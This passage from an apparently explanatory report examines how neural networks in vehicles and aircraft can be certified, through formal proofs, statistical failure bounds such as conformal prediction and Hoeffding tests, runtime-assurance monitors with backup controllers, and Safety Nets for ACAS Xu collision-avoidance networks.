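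A reader can trust the result without reading the whole proof. They need only trust the small program that checks Lean proofs and confirm that the statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis. That statement is short, and mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the hypothesis says.

The same ability could reduce the work of certification. AI could write the proofs about the system around a network, such as the one about the road in the crosswind example, which now require an expert in Agda. It could also search for barrier certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. Ammann expects trained networks to serve as certificates for systems too complex for anyone to write a certificate by hand.

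Making proofs easier to produce does not validate the model or the specification. In certification, the statement to be proved includes the equations of motion, the limits on wind and sensors, the range of images and the definition of safety. No community has agreed on these, and a mistake in any of them can make a correct proof irrelevant. Ammann accepts this, writing that as proof becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She adds that anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system in question and not to another, such as an earlier version of the network.

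Proofs that are easy to produce could even make a reviewer's work harder. An applicant might submit thousands of proved properties, many of them as weak as the cruise control property that a car without brakes would satisfy. The reviewer would have to work out which ones matter and whether an important one is missing.

On the other hand, engineers could use cheap proofs to explore their assumptions. For the crosswind car, the argument works whenever

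wind shift + 3 × sensor error ≤ 1.75

as long as the network keeps its own limit of 1.25. Cutting the sensor's error from 0.25 to 0.15 metres would therefore let the car cope with wind shifts of 1.3 instead of 1. For a realistic system nobody could read such a trade-off off a formula, but a machine could repeat the proof with hundreds of different limits and find where it fails. The engineers would then know which quantities to measure most carefully. They would still have to measure them, and real gusts have no sharp upper limit, so any limit they choose will hold only most of the time.

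## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Engineers who cannot set a hard limit on gusts or sensor errors may still be able to state how often a limit holds. Several families of theorems use a sample of cases to bound how often a system fails or exceeds a limit. The result usually includes two probabilities. The first, ε, is the maximum failure rate or error allowed. The second, δ, is the chance that the sample was misleading and the conclusion is false, so the confidence is 1 − δ. The 3/t bound has this form, with ε = 3/t and δ = 5%.

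### Generalisation bounds

A network usually makes fewer errors on the examples it learned from than on new ones. The difference between the two error rates is the generalisation gap, which EASA's objective LM-04 asks applicants to bound. As an example, EASA's *Concept Paper* prints this formula:

gap < √( (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

N is the number of training examples. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d measures the complexity of the family of models that training selects from. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label yes or no in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, d is 3, because lines can produce every labelling of some set of three points, but of no set of four.

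The training examples must be independent random draws from the conditions of use. With probability 1 − δ over those draws, the bound holds simultaneously for every model in the family, including the one that training selected.

Suppose d and N are both one million. The first term is then ln 2, or 0.69, and the confidence term adds almost nothing, so the gap can be as large as √0.69 = 0.83. A network with a perfect training score could therefore be wrong on 83% of new inputs, whereas random guessing between two labels is wrong only half the time. The bound is this weak because a family with d of one million can fit any labels, even random ones, on some sets of a million inputs. Reducing the gap to 0.1 would take about 730 million examples, and reducing it to 0.001 would take about 17 trillion.

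The bound is tighter for smaller models. With d of 1,000 and a million examples, the gap is at most 0.09. The MLEAP consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), which Airbus Protect, the testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis wrote for EASA, describes trials of several such bounds on aviation tasks. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. The consortium also warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so an applicant who relies on them could pick the worse of two networks.

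### Bounds from a separate test set

If developers fix the network before anyone draws the test cases, its complexity no longer matters. Each test is then like tossing a coin with an unknown bias, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed error rate can stray from the true one over n tests:

P(|test error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). A tolerance of 0.001 at 99.9% confidence requires about 3.8 million test cases, regardless of the network's size.

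Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible error rate, so it calls for more test cases than necessary when errors are rare. If the network makes no errors in the test, about 6,900 cases are enough to put the error rate below 0.001 at the same confidence, by the reasoning behind the 3/t bound. An applicant who expects very few errors should plan the test around that calculation and could need less than 1% as much data.

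The guarantee also depends on developers not using the test set to improve the network. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, cautions that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantee unless the process is carefully controlled. If developers fix 100 candidate networks in advance and submit the one with the best score, they must divide δ by 100 to cover all of them, which raises the requirement from 3.8 to 6.1 million cases. If they instead study the errors, retrain and test again on the same cases, this correction does not apply, because the new network depends on the test data. EASA notes that such a cycle may require a new test set, which is expensive when people have to label the images.

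### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds the size of an error. Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and developers compare 99 of its estimates with measured distances. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest. For K calibration cases, the rule is

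P(new error ≤ C) ≥ 1 − ε

where C is the calibration error with rank (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

The rule assumes exchangeability, meaning that the K + 1 cases would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but errors that grow as a camera lens gets dirty are not, because the latest error tends to be the largest. The rule needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution, so it also holds for a poor network, although C will then be large.

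The rank cannot exceed K, so K must be at least 1/ε − 1, which is 19 cases for ε = 5%, 999 for 0.1% and about a billion for one in a billion. With fewer cases, the rule requires an error larger than any in the sample. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) handles this by adding an infinite value to the list of errors, which makes the bound infinite and therefore useless.

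These figures are averages over possible calibration sets, and any one set may do worse. If developers draw the K calibration cases independently and take the largest error among them as C, the chance that more than a share ε of new errors exceed C is at most (1 − ε)^K. The same formula applies to a test without failures, so limiting ε to one in a billion at 95% confidence again takes 3 billion cases.

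#### Networks too large to verify exactly

Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV, a tool in the 2025 verification competition, included a conformal method for networks and inputs too large for its other methods. The competition's scoring has no separate category for probabilistic answers, but an applicant for certification could not offer such an answer as a formal proof under DO-333.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, apply conformal prediction to networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. The user chooses a set of disturbances, such as the darkening of some bright pixels, and a probability distribution over them. The method then works as follows:

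1. It runs the network on up to 4,000 randomly disturbed copies of one image and encloses the outputs, in compressed form, in a convex region.
2. It runs 8,000 more copies and measures how far their outputs fall outside that region.
3. It enlarges the region by an amount based on the second-largest of these distances.
4. It counts a pixel as robust if every output in the enlarged region gives that pixel its original label.

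With 99.7% confidence, the enlarged region contains the network's output for at least 99.9% of disturbed copies. For three networks with 5 to 15 million parameters, the analysis took 6 to 18 minutes on average.

Treating the pixels separately would take far more samples. The street scenes in one of the data sets have 691,200 pixels each. If the chance of any error is bounded by adding up the chances for individual pixels, keeping the total below 0.1% allows each pixel a chance of only about 1.4 in a billion, which would take some 690 million samples. Conformal prediction avoids this by giving the whole output a single score.

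A deterministic verifier's proof would cover every disturbance in the set, but this guarantee can leave out up to 0.1% of them by probability, and an attacker would look for failures there. The confidence also applies to each image separately. Hashemi and colleagues tested 200 images, so at 99.7% confidence for each, up to 0.6 of the guarantees would be false on average.

#### Supplying the limits for a closed-loop proof

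A closed-loop proof about a camera-based system needs a limit on perception error, which conformal prediction can provide. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, describe the output of a perception network as

y = g(x) + v

where x is the true state, g(x) is the quantity the network should report, such as the car's position in its lane, and v is the error. They do not model the camera. They use recorded runs to bound v with a chosen probability, and a reachability tool then encloses every state that the system could reach with errors inside the bound. If the bound holds throughout a run with 95% probability and the enclosure avoids all unsafe states, the system stays safe with at least 95% probability.

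The time steps within a run are not exchangeable, because an error in a camera's position estimate in one frame will probably recur in the next. Whole runs can be exchangeable if they start from independently drawn states under the same conditions. A common workaround is to compare each time step across runs and divide the allowed failure probability among the steps. For 100 steps and a total of 5%, each step gets 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 runs and tends to give loose bounds. Recording only the largest error in each run needs as few as 19 runs, but then a single difficult moment determines the limit for the whole run.

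Geng and colleagues instead set different limits on perception error for different regions of the state space. Perception errors often depend on the state, since camera images blur at high speed and laser pulses reflect badly at some angles. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by varying and combining them, chooses the regions. They tested the method on a simulated car that uses images to climb out of a valley and on a tenth-scale racing car with a laser sensor. For both, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with limits that varied by time. However, when a reachable set overlaps several regions, the tool has to follow several branches, and it loses some precision by merging similar ones to save time.

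Lindemann and colleagues also survey how engineers can use the same kind of bound in control. A robot could predict where pedestrians will walk, calculate C from past prediction errors, and stay at least that far from the predicted paths. But pedestrians may react to the robot, so a new controller could change the distribution that the calibration data came from.

### The scenario approach

Engineers sometimes use a sample to choose a design as well as to test it. The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, covers this case. The engineers choose the best values of d adjustable numbers that meet a requirement in all N sampled scenarios. If the scenarios are independent and the optimisation problem is convex, which means that any local optimum is the best overall, the design fails in at most a share ε of new scenarios with confidence 1 − δ, provided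 that

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + d)

Suppose engineers want a limit on the error in the distance estimate, and the limit varies with speed, light and other conditions according to ten coefficients. They choose the coefficients that make the limit as tight as possible on average while covering every measured error. They need about 33,800 measurements to be 99.9% confident that at most one new error in 1,000 will exceed the limit. Each additional coefficient requires 2,000 more measurements.

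Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so this theorem cannot certify the network's weights. It is useful for simpler quantities related to the network, such as error limits and safety margins.

### Randomised smoothing

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed the standard form of randomised smoothing for classifiers in 2019. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each and chooses the most frequent label. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the top label has a probability of at least p, which must be more than one half, no disturbance smaller than

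R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's values.

If σ is 0.25 and the network gives the same label to all of 1,000 noisy copies, then at 99.9% confidence p is at least 0.993 and R is about 0.62. For an image with 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, this would allow every value to change by nearly 3/255. Using 100,000 copies would raise R only to about 0.95.

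The only random element is the noise, which developers choose, so the guarantee does not depend on how often different images occur in service. It also covers the worst disturbance within the radius. But it applies to the smoothed classifier, so the equipment must process many noisy copies of each image in operation. Like the local evaluations that EASA describes, it concerns one image and its near copies. For networks that label every pixel, Hashemi and colleagues note that the guarantee weakens as possible errors add up across pixels.

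### A failure limit set by the regulator

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose basing approval on a statistical bound. They object that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require acceptable risk without giving a number or a way to check it. Under their proposal, an authority would first publicly set the maximum failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. They compare this to setting a speed limit, where society implicitly accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. A statistical test would then determine whether the system meets the limit.

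Aviation authorities already set failure limits according to severity, so the first stage would change more in other industries.

The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes an input that the network classifies correctly and creates randomly disturbed copies of it. For each copy, it records the network's highest score for any wrong label. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, after a mathematical transformation if necessary. From the fitted curve, it calculates the probability that a wrong label's score crosses a set threshold.

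gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs in one category, such as images containing a pedestrian. It averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the total is within the authority's limit. Neither tool needs the network's weights, so an outside laboratory could test a closed commercial model and repeat the test after every update.

#### What the experiments support

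The accuracy figures that Levy and Perl cite come from earlier work on RoMA. On ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates differed by less than 1% from exact calculations and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test of a language model on text with random typing errors, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. The scores in that test did not follow a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee did not apply, even though the estimates were accurate.

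Levy and Perl's own case study is an automatic emergency braking system that is allowed one failure in a billion hours. They divide this allowance among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. They explain how a test would produce a pass or a fail, but report no sample size or measured failure rate. The study therefore illustrates the procedure without showing that a real braking system could pass.

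Accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point is good when the answer is 94%, but it gives little support to a claim of one in a billion. On a normal curve, that probability lies six standard deviations from the mean, much further out than any practical sample reaches. RoMA needs few samples because it assumes the shape of the curve where it has no data. Suppose a network fails on one disturbed copy in a million and its scores otherwise fit the curve. A run with 10,000 copies has a 1% chance of including such a failure, so RoMA could report a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is a thousand times higher.

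gRoMA's margin creates the opposite problem. For the margin alone to be no more than one in a billion at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. No braking system could pass at that limit with a feasible sample, however safe it was.

The test also leaves out images that the network gets wrong before any disturbance. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred in clear conditions could still score well on the other 99, so the authority would need separate evidence of accuracy on undisturbed images. RoMA gives a probability per disturbed image, while the limit is per hour. Converting one to the other requires knowing how many relevant images an hour of driving contains and how errors cluster.

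Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and that Hoeffding's inequality may reject safe systems. They also acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the scores are not normally distributed, and suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until they are. Developers who try many ranges are more likely to find one where the scores look normal by chance, so they would need to confirm the result on fresh samples.

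The first stage does not depend on these tools. An authority could set a limit and accept a count of failures on independent test cases, without assuming anything about the shape of the curve. Levy and Perl list conformal prediction among the methods to investigate next.

### Very low rates and changed conditions

Apart from the VC bound, these methods need about the same number of cases for a large network as for a small one, and most of them can work without access to the network's internals. They can therefore provide evidence about networks that no deterministic verifier can handle. The table gives the number of cases they need at 99.9% confidence, except for randomised smoothing, which bounds the size of a disturbance instead of a failure rate.

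| Method | What is random | Main assumption | Cases for 1 in 1,000 | Cases for 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC bound, complexity of one million | Training examples | Independent examples from the conditions of use | 17 trillion | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Separate test set, Hoeffding | Test cases | As above, with the network fixed beforehand | 3.8 million | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Separate test set, no failures | Test cases | As above | 6,900 | 6.9 billion |
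| Conformal prediction, largest error | Calibration cases | As above | 6,900 | 6.9 billion |
| Scenario approach, ten coefficients | Scenarios | Independent scenarios and a convex problem | 33,800 | 34 billion |

Computers can generate and test samples quickly. A hundred processors, each testing 1,000 images a second, could test 6.9 billion disturbed images within a day. But the resulting bound would hold only for the distribution that the program samples from, so any error in the simulator's model would remain.

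Even with real data, conditions can change after calibration. If developers know how the frequencies have changed, they can reweight the calibration cases, as in importance sampling. If snowy approaches rise from one in 1,000 to one in ten, each snowy case counts about a hundred times as much. But 10,000 calibration cases would include only about ten snowy ones, so there would still be little evidence about snow.

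If developers do not know what has changed, they can use robust conformal prediction, which allows for any new distribution within a stated distance of the old one. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) combines this with reachability analysis. One suitable distance is the total variation D, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It follows that

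P(new error > C) ≤ P(old error > C) + D

If D is at most 3% and the developers can tolerate 5%, they calibrate for 2%, which takes at least 49 cases instead of 19. This adjustment works well for moderate failure rates. For a limit of one in a billion, D would have to be smaller than one in a billion. If one flight in 10,000 meets a kind of weather absent from the calibration data, D is at least one in 10,000.

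An average failure rate can also hide a dangerous condition even if operating conditions have not changed since calibration. A limit that fails in 1% of all cases could fail in 20% of cases in fog if fog is rare. Developers can calibrate each condition separately, but each then needs its own set of cases. For ten kinds of weather and a permitted failure rate of one in 1,000, they would need at least 9,990 calibration cases instead of 999, and cases from the rarest weather would take the longest to collect.

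## Designs in which only a simple part needs proof

An applicant who cannot collect enough cases from fog or snow can instead change the design so that a mistake by the network no longer leads to an accident. The network stays in control during ordinary operation, but a simple conventional component checks it and can override it. The applicant then needs a proof only for the conventional component.

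### The simplex design

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. It uses four components:

- a learned controller, which nobody has proved safe
- a backup controller, simple enough to prove, which can bring the vehicle to a safe state and keep it there
- a runtime monitor, which checks whether the learned controller can safely stay in charge
- a switch, which passes one controller's commands to the vehicle

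*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea to 1998, when Seto and colleagues proposed the "simplex architecture" for control systems. Sha applied it to aircraft in 2001 and described it as using simplicity to control complexity.

The backup can be far less capable than the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to the design. On a taxiway, for example, the network might steer an aircraft to its gate, while the backup can only stop it.

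### When the monitor has to act

A monitor must switch to the backup controller before the vehicle is in danger, because the backup needs time and space to work. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), a study of flight planning for air taxis, defines a backup set as a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves while the backup controller is in charge. The monitor checks a candidate trajectory, in which the vehicle follows the learned controller's plan until a switching time and the backup controller from then on. The learned controller may act only if the backup controller could still bring the vehicle safely to the backup set from whatever state comes next.

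Suppose a car is travelling at v = 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. Its network chooses an acceleration a, of at most 2 metres per second squared, every T = 0.1 seconds. The backup brakes at b = 6 metres per second squared, and the backup set contains every state in which the car is standing still short of the obstacle. The monitor accepts the network's choice only if

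d − (vT + aT²/2) ≥ (v + aT)²/(2b)

The left side is the distance that will remain after the next tenth of a second, and the right side is the distance the car will then need to stop. If the network outputs an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car covers 2.0 metres in that time, reaches 20.2 metres per second, and then needs 34.0 metres to stop. So the monitor allows this only if the obstacle is at least 36.0 metres away.

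A simpler monitor might check only whether the car could stop in time if it braked now. Stopping takes 33.3 metres, so with the obstacle 34 metres away, this monitor would let the network accelerate the car. A tenth of a second later, the car would have 32 metres left and need 34 to stop, so it would hit the obstacle even with the brakes fully on.

The proof that the correct rule works is short. The monitor accepts an action only after establishing that the backup can still stop the car before the obstacle once that action is taken. If the monitor rejects the next action, the backup takes over in a state from which it can stop in time. A car that starts in such a state therefore never reaches the obstacle. The proof does not depend on the network's weights or training data, so it holds for a network of any size and still holds after retraining.

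Whether the monitor prevents a collision depends on how hard the car can brake. If a wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, a car that the monitor allowed to accelerate when it was 36 metres from the obstacle would hit it at about 14 metres per second.

The monitor needs one line of arithmetic for a car on a straight road, but for an aircraft that can turn, climb and meet gusts, it may have to compute a set containing every state the aircraft could reach from its current one. Tools for this kind of reachability analysis can take minutes or hours, and a monitor has to finish before the next command is due.

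### Correcting an action instead of switching

With the obstacle 35.5 metres away, the car may not accelerate but may hold its speed, which requires 35.3 metres. A simplex switch would reject the acceleration and hand control to the backup, which would brake hard. A shield would instead replace the rejected action with an acceptable one, here holding the speed, and leave the network in charge. Researchers often use shields with reinforcement learning, where the shield can also block dangerous actions while the system is still learning.

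The car would gain little from this shield, because a tenth of a second later only nearly full braking would be acceptable. A control barrier function makes the change more gradual. It assigns a number h to every state, with h ≥ 0 in the states to protect (the opposite sign from the barrier certificates described earlier), and limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. The constant α determines how late the filter can correct the network's action. At each moment, the filter considers only actions that satisfy the inequality and chooses the one closest to the network's choice.

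For the car, h can be the distance left over after a full stop, d − v²/(2b). The inequality then becomes a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ b · (αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to the obstacle | Highest acceleration allowed, m/s² |
|---|---|
| 60 m | 2 |
| 53 m | 0 |
| 43 m | −3 |
| 33 m | −6 (full braking) |

The filter begins to restrict the network at 60 metres instead of 36, but it never has to brake suddenly. Full braking satisfies the inequality whenever h is at least zero, so the filter always has an acceptable action. For vehicles with more complicated movement, finding an h with this property can be as hard as finding a barrier certificate. The formula assumes continuous control, so a controller that acts at discrete time steps needs an additional margin.

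### Demonstrations on aircraft

The US Air Force has a system of this kind in service, with a human pilot in the network's place. Its F-16 fighters carry an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses as an example. The system leaves the pilot in control until a ground impact is imminent, then flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of nearby terrain. The monitor works without identifying why the commands are wrong, whether they come from an unconscious pilot or a faulty network.

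A filter based on a control barrier function has also flown on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), the filter passed all 14 test points in flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. In some of them, the pilot tried to break the limits. The filter smoothly blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller.

Fourteen successes are weak statistical evidence by themselves, since a system that fails one time in six has about an 8% chance of passing all 14 tests. They are useful because they check the filter's mathematical model against a real aircraft at its limits. The flights tested the filter with human commands, and a network might make different mistakes, but the filter's guarantee does not depend on who or what issues the commands.

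Kohler (2026), in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that in April 2026 the Air Force used the X-62 VISTA to test safety rules that stop autonomous vehicles from exceeding limits their users set. Kohler does not say how often the rules had to intervene.

Demonstrations with neural networks have mostly involved taxiing and collision avoidance. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. In one run, the network had been trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. A monitor predicted how far the aircraft would stray from the centre line, and slowed or stopped it in time.

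Collins and Boeing later tried the approach in flight, with one aircraft avoiding another. In the arrangement shown in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a neural network and a conventional planner each propose an avoidance route. Collins's software predicts the paths of both aircraft under each proposal and selects a plan. The team ran the system with a moving storm cell, and also with a deliberately defective network.

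The networks in this field need supervision. According to Cofer, a verifier found that a Boeing collision avoidance network failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) describes another learned system, demonstrated live at an airport in Washington State in 2021, and concludes that the system needs a monitor because of its relatively high number of failures.

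A network may behave well throughout a flight test, in which case the test never exercises the monitor's ability to intervene. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) addresses this in a hypothetical test of a network that flies an aircraft back into formation. In some flights, a scripted controller would replace the network and force the collision avoidance and boundary protection to act, while a safety pilot stood by to take over. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of a similar separation on small drones. The assurance software ran independently of the unassured autopilot, and either the software or the pilot could start an emergency procedure.

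These demonstrations show that monitors can catch faults that engineers planted or expected. There have been too few demonstrations to show how often a monitor would miss a fault in service, which is why the proof about the monitor and backup matters.

### What the ASTM practice requires

The main industry standard for runtime assurance is F3269, from the standards body ASTM. The first edition appeared in 2017 and the current one in 2021. ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft but expects parts of it to suit crewed ones. It covers any function that was not developed using accepted aviation processes, including machine learning and commercial software whose source code is unavailable.

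The designer defines two boundaries. When the aircraft crosses the inner one, the trigger threshold, the monitor activates the backup. If the aircraft crosses the outer one, the assurance system has failed. For a drone that must stay within a field, for example, the threshold might be 50 metres inside the fence. The designer has to make the gap between the boundaries wide enough to allow for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

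ASTM also requires the designer to calculate where the protection works:

coverage = (states where some backup works) ∩ (states where some monitor works)

The aircraft may use the unassured function only inside this region. Suppose a drone's only backup is a parachute that needs 60 metres of height, and its monitor needs satellite positioning. The drone could use its network only above 60 metres and with good satellite reception. The designer would have to add another backup for the drone to use the network during take-off and landing. The formula can also make the region too large, because a monitor and a backup that both work in a state may not work together. Nagarajan and colleagues state the condition more carefully, requiring a monitor that can trigger a suitable backup.

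According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who include an FAA software specialist and a Boeing engineer, the monitor and backup in a runtime assurance design need the same assurance level as the function they constrain. If the network performs a Level A function, both must be Level A, so runtime assurance does not lower the standard of development.

Suppose the network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor or backup fails on one such occasion in a million. An accident would then happen once in a billion hours. The applicant gains because the network only needs a failure rate that developers can measure, but the grade stays the same because nearly all of the safety comes from the monitor and backup. If fog causes most of the network's mistakes and also disables the monitor one time in a hundred, accidents would happen about once in 100,000 hours.

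The main practical benefit is easier updates. ASTM intends the design to let developers change the unassured function after approval with little further certification work. The proof about the monitor and backup still applies after each retraining, unlike a record of test miles. ASTM warns designers not to use the approach as a substitute for a well-designed function.

Using the practice does not guarantee approval. ASTM notes that when it wrote the 2021 edition, authorities had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA-sponsored report from June 2026, assesses runtime assurance alongside other methods, based on work done between September 2021 and September 2024. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research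 on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. It concludes that using AI safely in critical systems still requires significant advances.

### Proving the monitor's program

A proof about the braking rule is of little use if the program in the car computes something else. NASA writes monitors for experimental drones and rovers in Copilot, a language whose compiler turns a short specification into a C program. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* describes a tool that Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) built to check each translation.

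The tool, CopilotVerifier, represents the specification and the C program as two sets of formulas. It then proves that if the two are in matching states and receive the same input, they trigger the same actions and move to matching states. Applying this step repeatedly extends the proof to input sequences of any length. The method suits monitors because their generated programs contain no loops or recursion.

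While developing the tool, the team found several bugs in Copilot. In one, the C program gave the sign of zero as 1, although the specification defined it as 0. A monitor that used the sign of the vertical speed to detect a climb could therefore have treated level flight as climbing. The compiler's developers have since fixed the bugs. By using existing verification software, the team completed the project in just under a year, whereas researchers have spent many years verifying whole compilers.

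Scott and colleagues point out that such a proof does not validate the specification. In one of their examples, a thermostat turns on the heating when the average of the last five temperatures is below 18 degrees. If an engineer mistakenly typed 81 in the specification, the C program would heat the room to 81 degrees and the proof would still succeed. For the braking car, validation would mean justifying the figure of 6 metres per second squared.

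### Safety Nets

When a network approximates a table, engineers can find its mistakes before flight and store the correct answers. A Safety Net combines the network with a small table of these corrections. For each input, the equipment checks the corrections first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

Mathieu Damour and colleagues published the original method in 2021 for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the method divides the input space into boxes whose edges lie at the table's grid values. A fast verifier checks whether the network's advice is consistent with the table throughout each box, and two slower ones, Reluplex and Planet, check the boxes it leaves undecided. If none of them can prove agreement, the table's entries for that box go into the corrections, so an inconclusive result only requires some extra memory.

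Damour and colleagues tested a restricted case, with both aircraft at constant speeds and the time variable fixed at zero. This left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. Their two best networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%. The corrections took only 162 and 39 kilobytes, but the networks took 122 and 218 megabytes.

A 2026 study by Christensen and colleagues replaced formal verification tools with an exhaustive check. They ran every grid point of the HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS tables through the networks and stored each point where the network chose a different advisory from the table. The check covers all values of the time variable.

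| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Average time per decision on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both systems would fit in the 512 MB of a current flight management computer, and their response times are far below the one second between advisories. The VerticalCAS corrections are large partly because each takes about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the whole system to about 20 MiB (a MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte).

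#### Between the grid points

The exhaustive check guarantees the right advisory only at grid points, so the equipment rounds each real state to the nearest grid point before looking it up. The original table-based systems interpolate the scores instead, and the two methods can disagree. Suppose "climb" scores 1 higher than "clear of conflict" at one altitude on the grid and 9 lower at the next. Interpolation would change the advice a tenth of the way from the first altitude to the second, while rounding would change it halfway. Between those two positions, which is 40% of the interval, the Safety Net orders a climb where the original system would issue no alert. The box method avoids such disagreements by proving agreement over continuous regions. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to such regions for future work.

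Rounding also weakens the case for using a network at all. A Safety Net that is right at every grid point and rounds every other input to a grid point gives the same advice as a plain list with one advisory per point. At one byte per advisory, that list would take about 35 MiB for VerticalCAS and 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS, less than the Safety Nets that the study built. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a full table-based ACAS X, which takes at least 4 GiB but covers more conditions and stores scores for every advisory. The compact format they propose would make the VerticalCAS Safety Net smaller than the list, but still more than half its size.

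A network might save more space on the full systems, where a plain list would be too big. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu has roughly 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for each HorizontalCAS network. If the networks were still right for 99.65% of states, each part would need about 4 million corrections. At 13 bytes per correction, 40 parts would take more than 2 GB, so the networks would have to be considerably more accurate to fit.

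#### Faults in the table

Both methods treat the table as correct. If the table advises a descent towards the intruder in some state, the Safety Net does the same, and the corrections would overrule the network even if its advice there were better. Christensen and colleagues argue that their exhaustive check reduces the gap in EASA's objective LM-04 to zero, but that gap is only between the network and the table, so closing it doesn't show that following the table is safe.

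The applicant inherits both the evidence for the table and the table's faults. ACAS X has been tested in millions of simulated encounters and hundreds of test flights, and an applicant whose system gave identical advice could rely on those results. Because of the rounding, the newer Safety Nets do not give identical advice, so an applicant would have to repeat at least some of the simulations. Neither method can be used for a camera-based network, which has no table.

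### When the monitor cannot trust its sensors

The rule for the braking car uses the distance to the obstacle. If another network estimates that distance from a camera, the proof again depends on an unproved component. An estimate 10 metres too long would let the car accelerate with the obstacle only 26 metres away, and the car would then hit it at about 11 metres per second. If the network missed the obstacle, the monitor would never intervene.

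Under ASTM's practice, the monitor and backup may use only assured data. An input manager rejects impossible values, compares sensor readings and checks whether they fit known patterns of movement. These checks work well for speed and altitude, which several conventional sensors measure. They are harder to apply to a pedestrian or an unmarked runway, which may be visible only to the camera.

Designers can sometimes give the monitor a different sensor from the network's. A radar can measure the distance to a large obstacle without machine learning, and satellite positioning can show whether an aircraft is near the centre of a runway. But if the conventional sensor is accurate and available everywhere, a conventional controller could often use it to replace the network entirely. The design is most useful where the network needs detailed information to perform well and the monitor needs only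 rough information to keep the vehicle safe.

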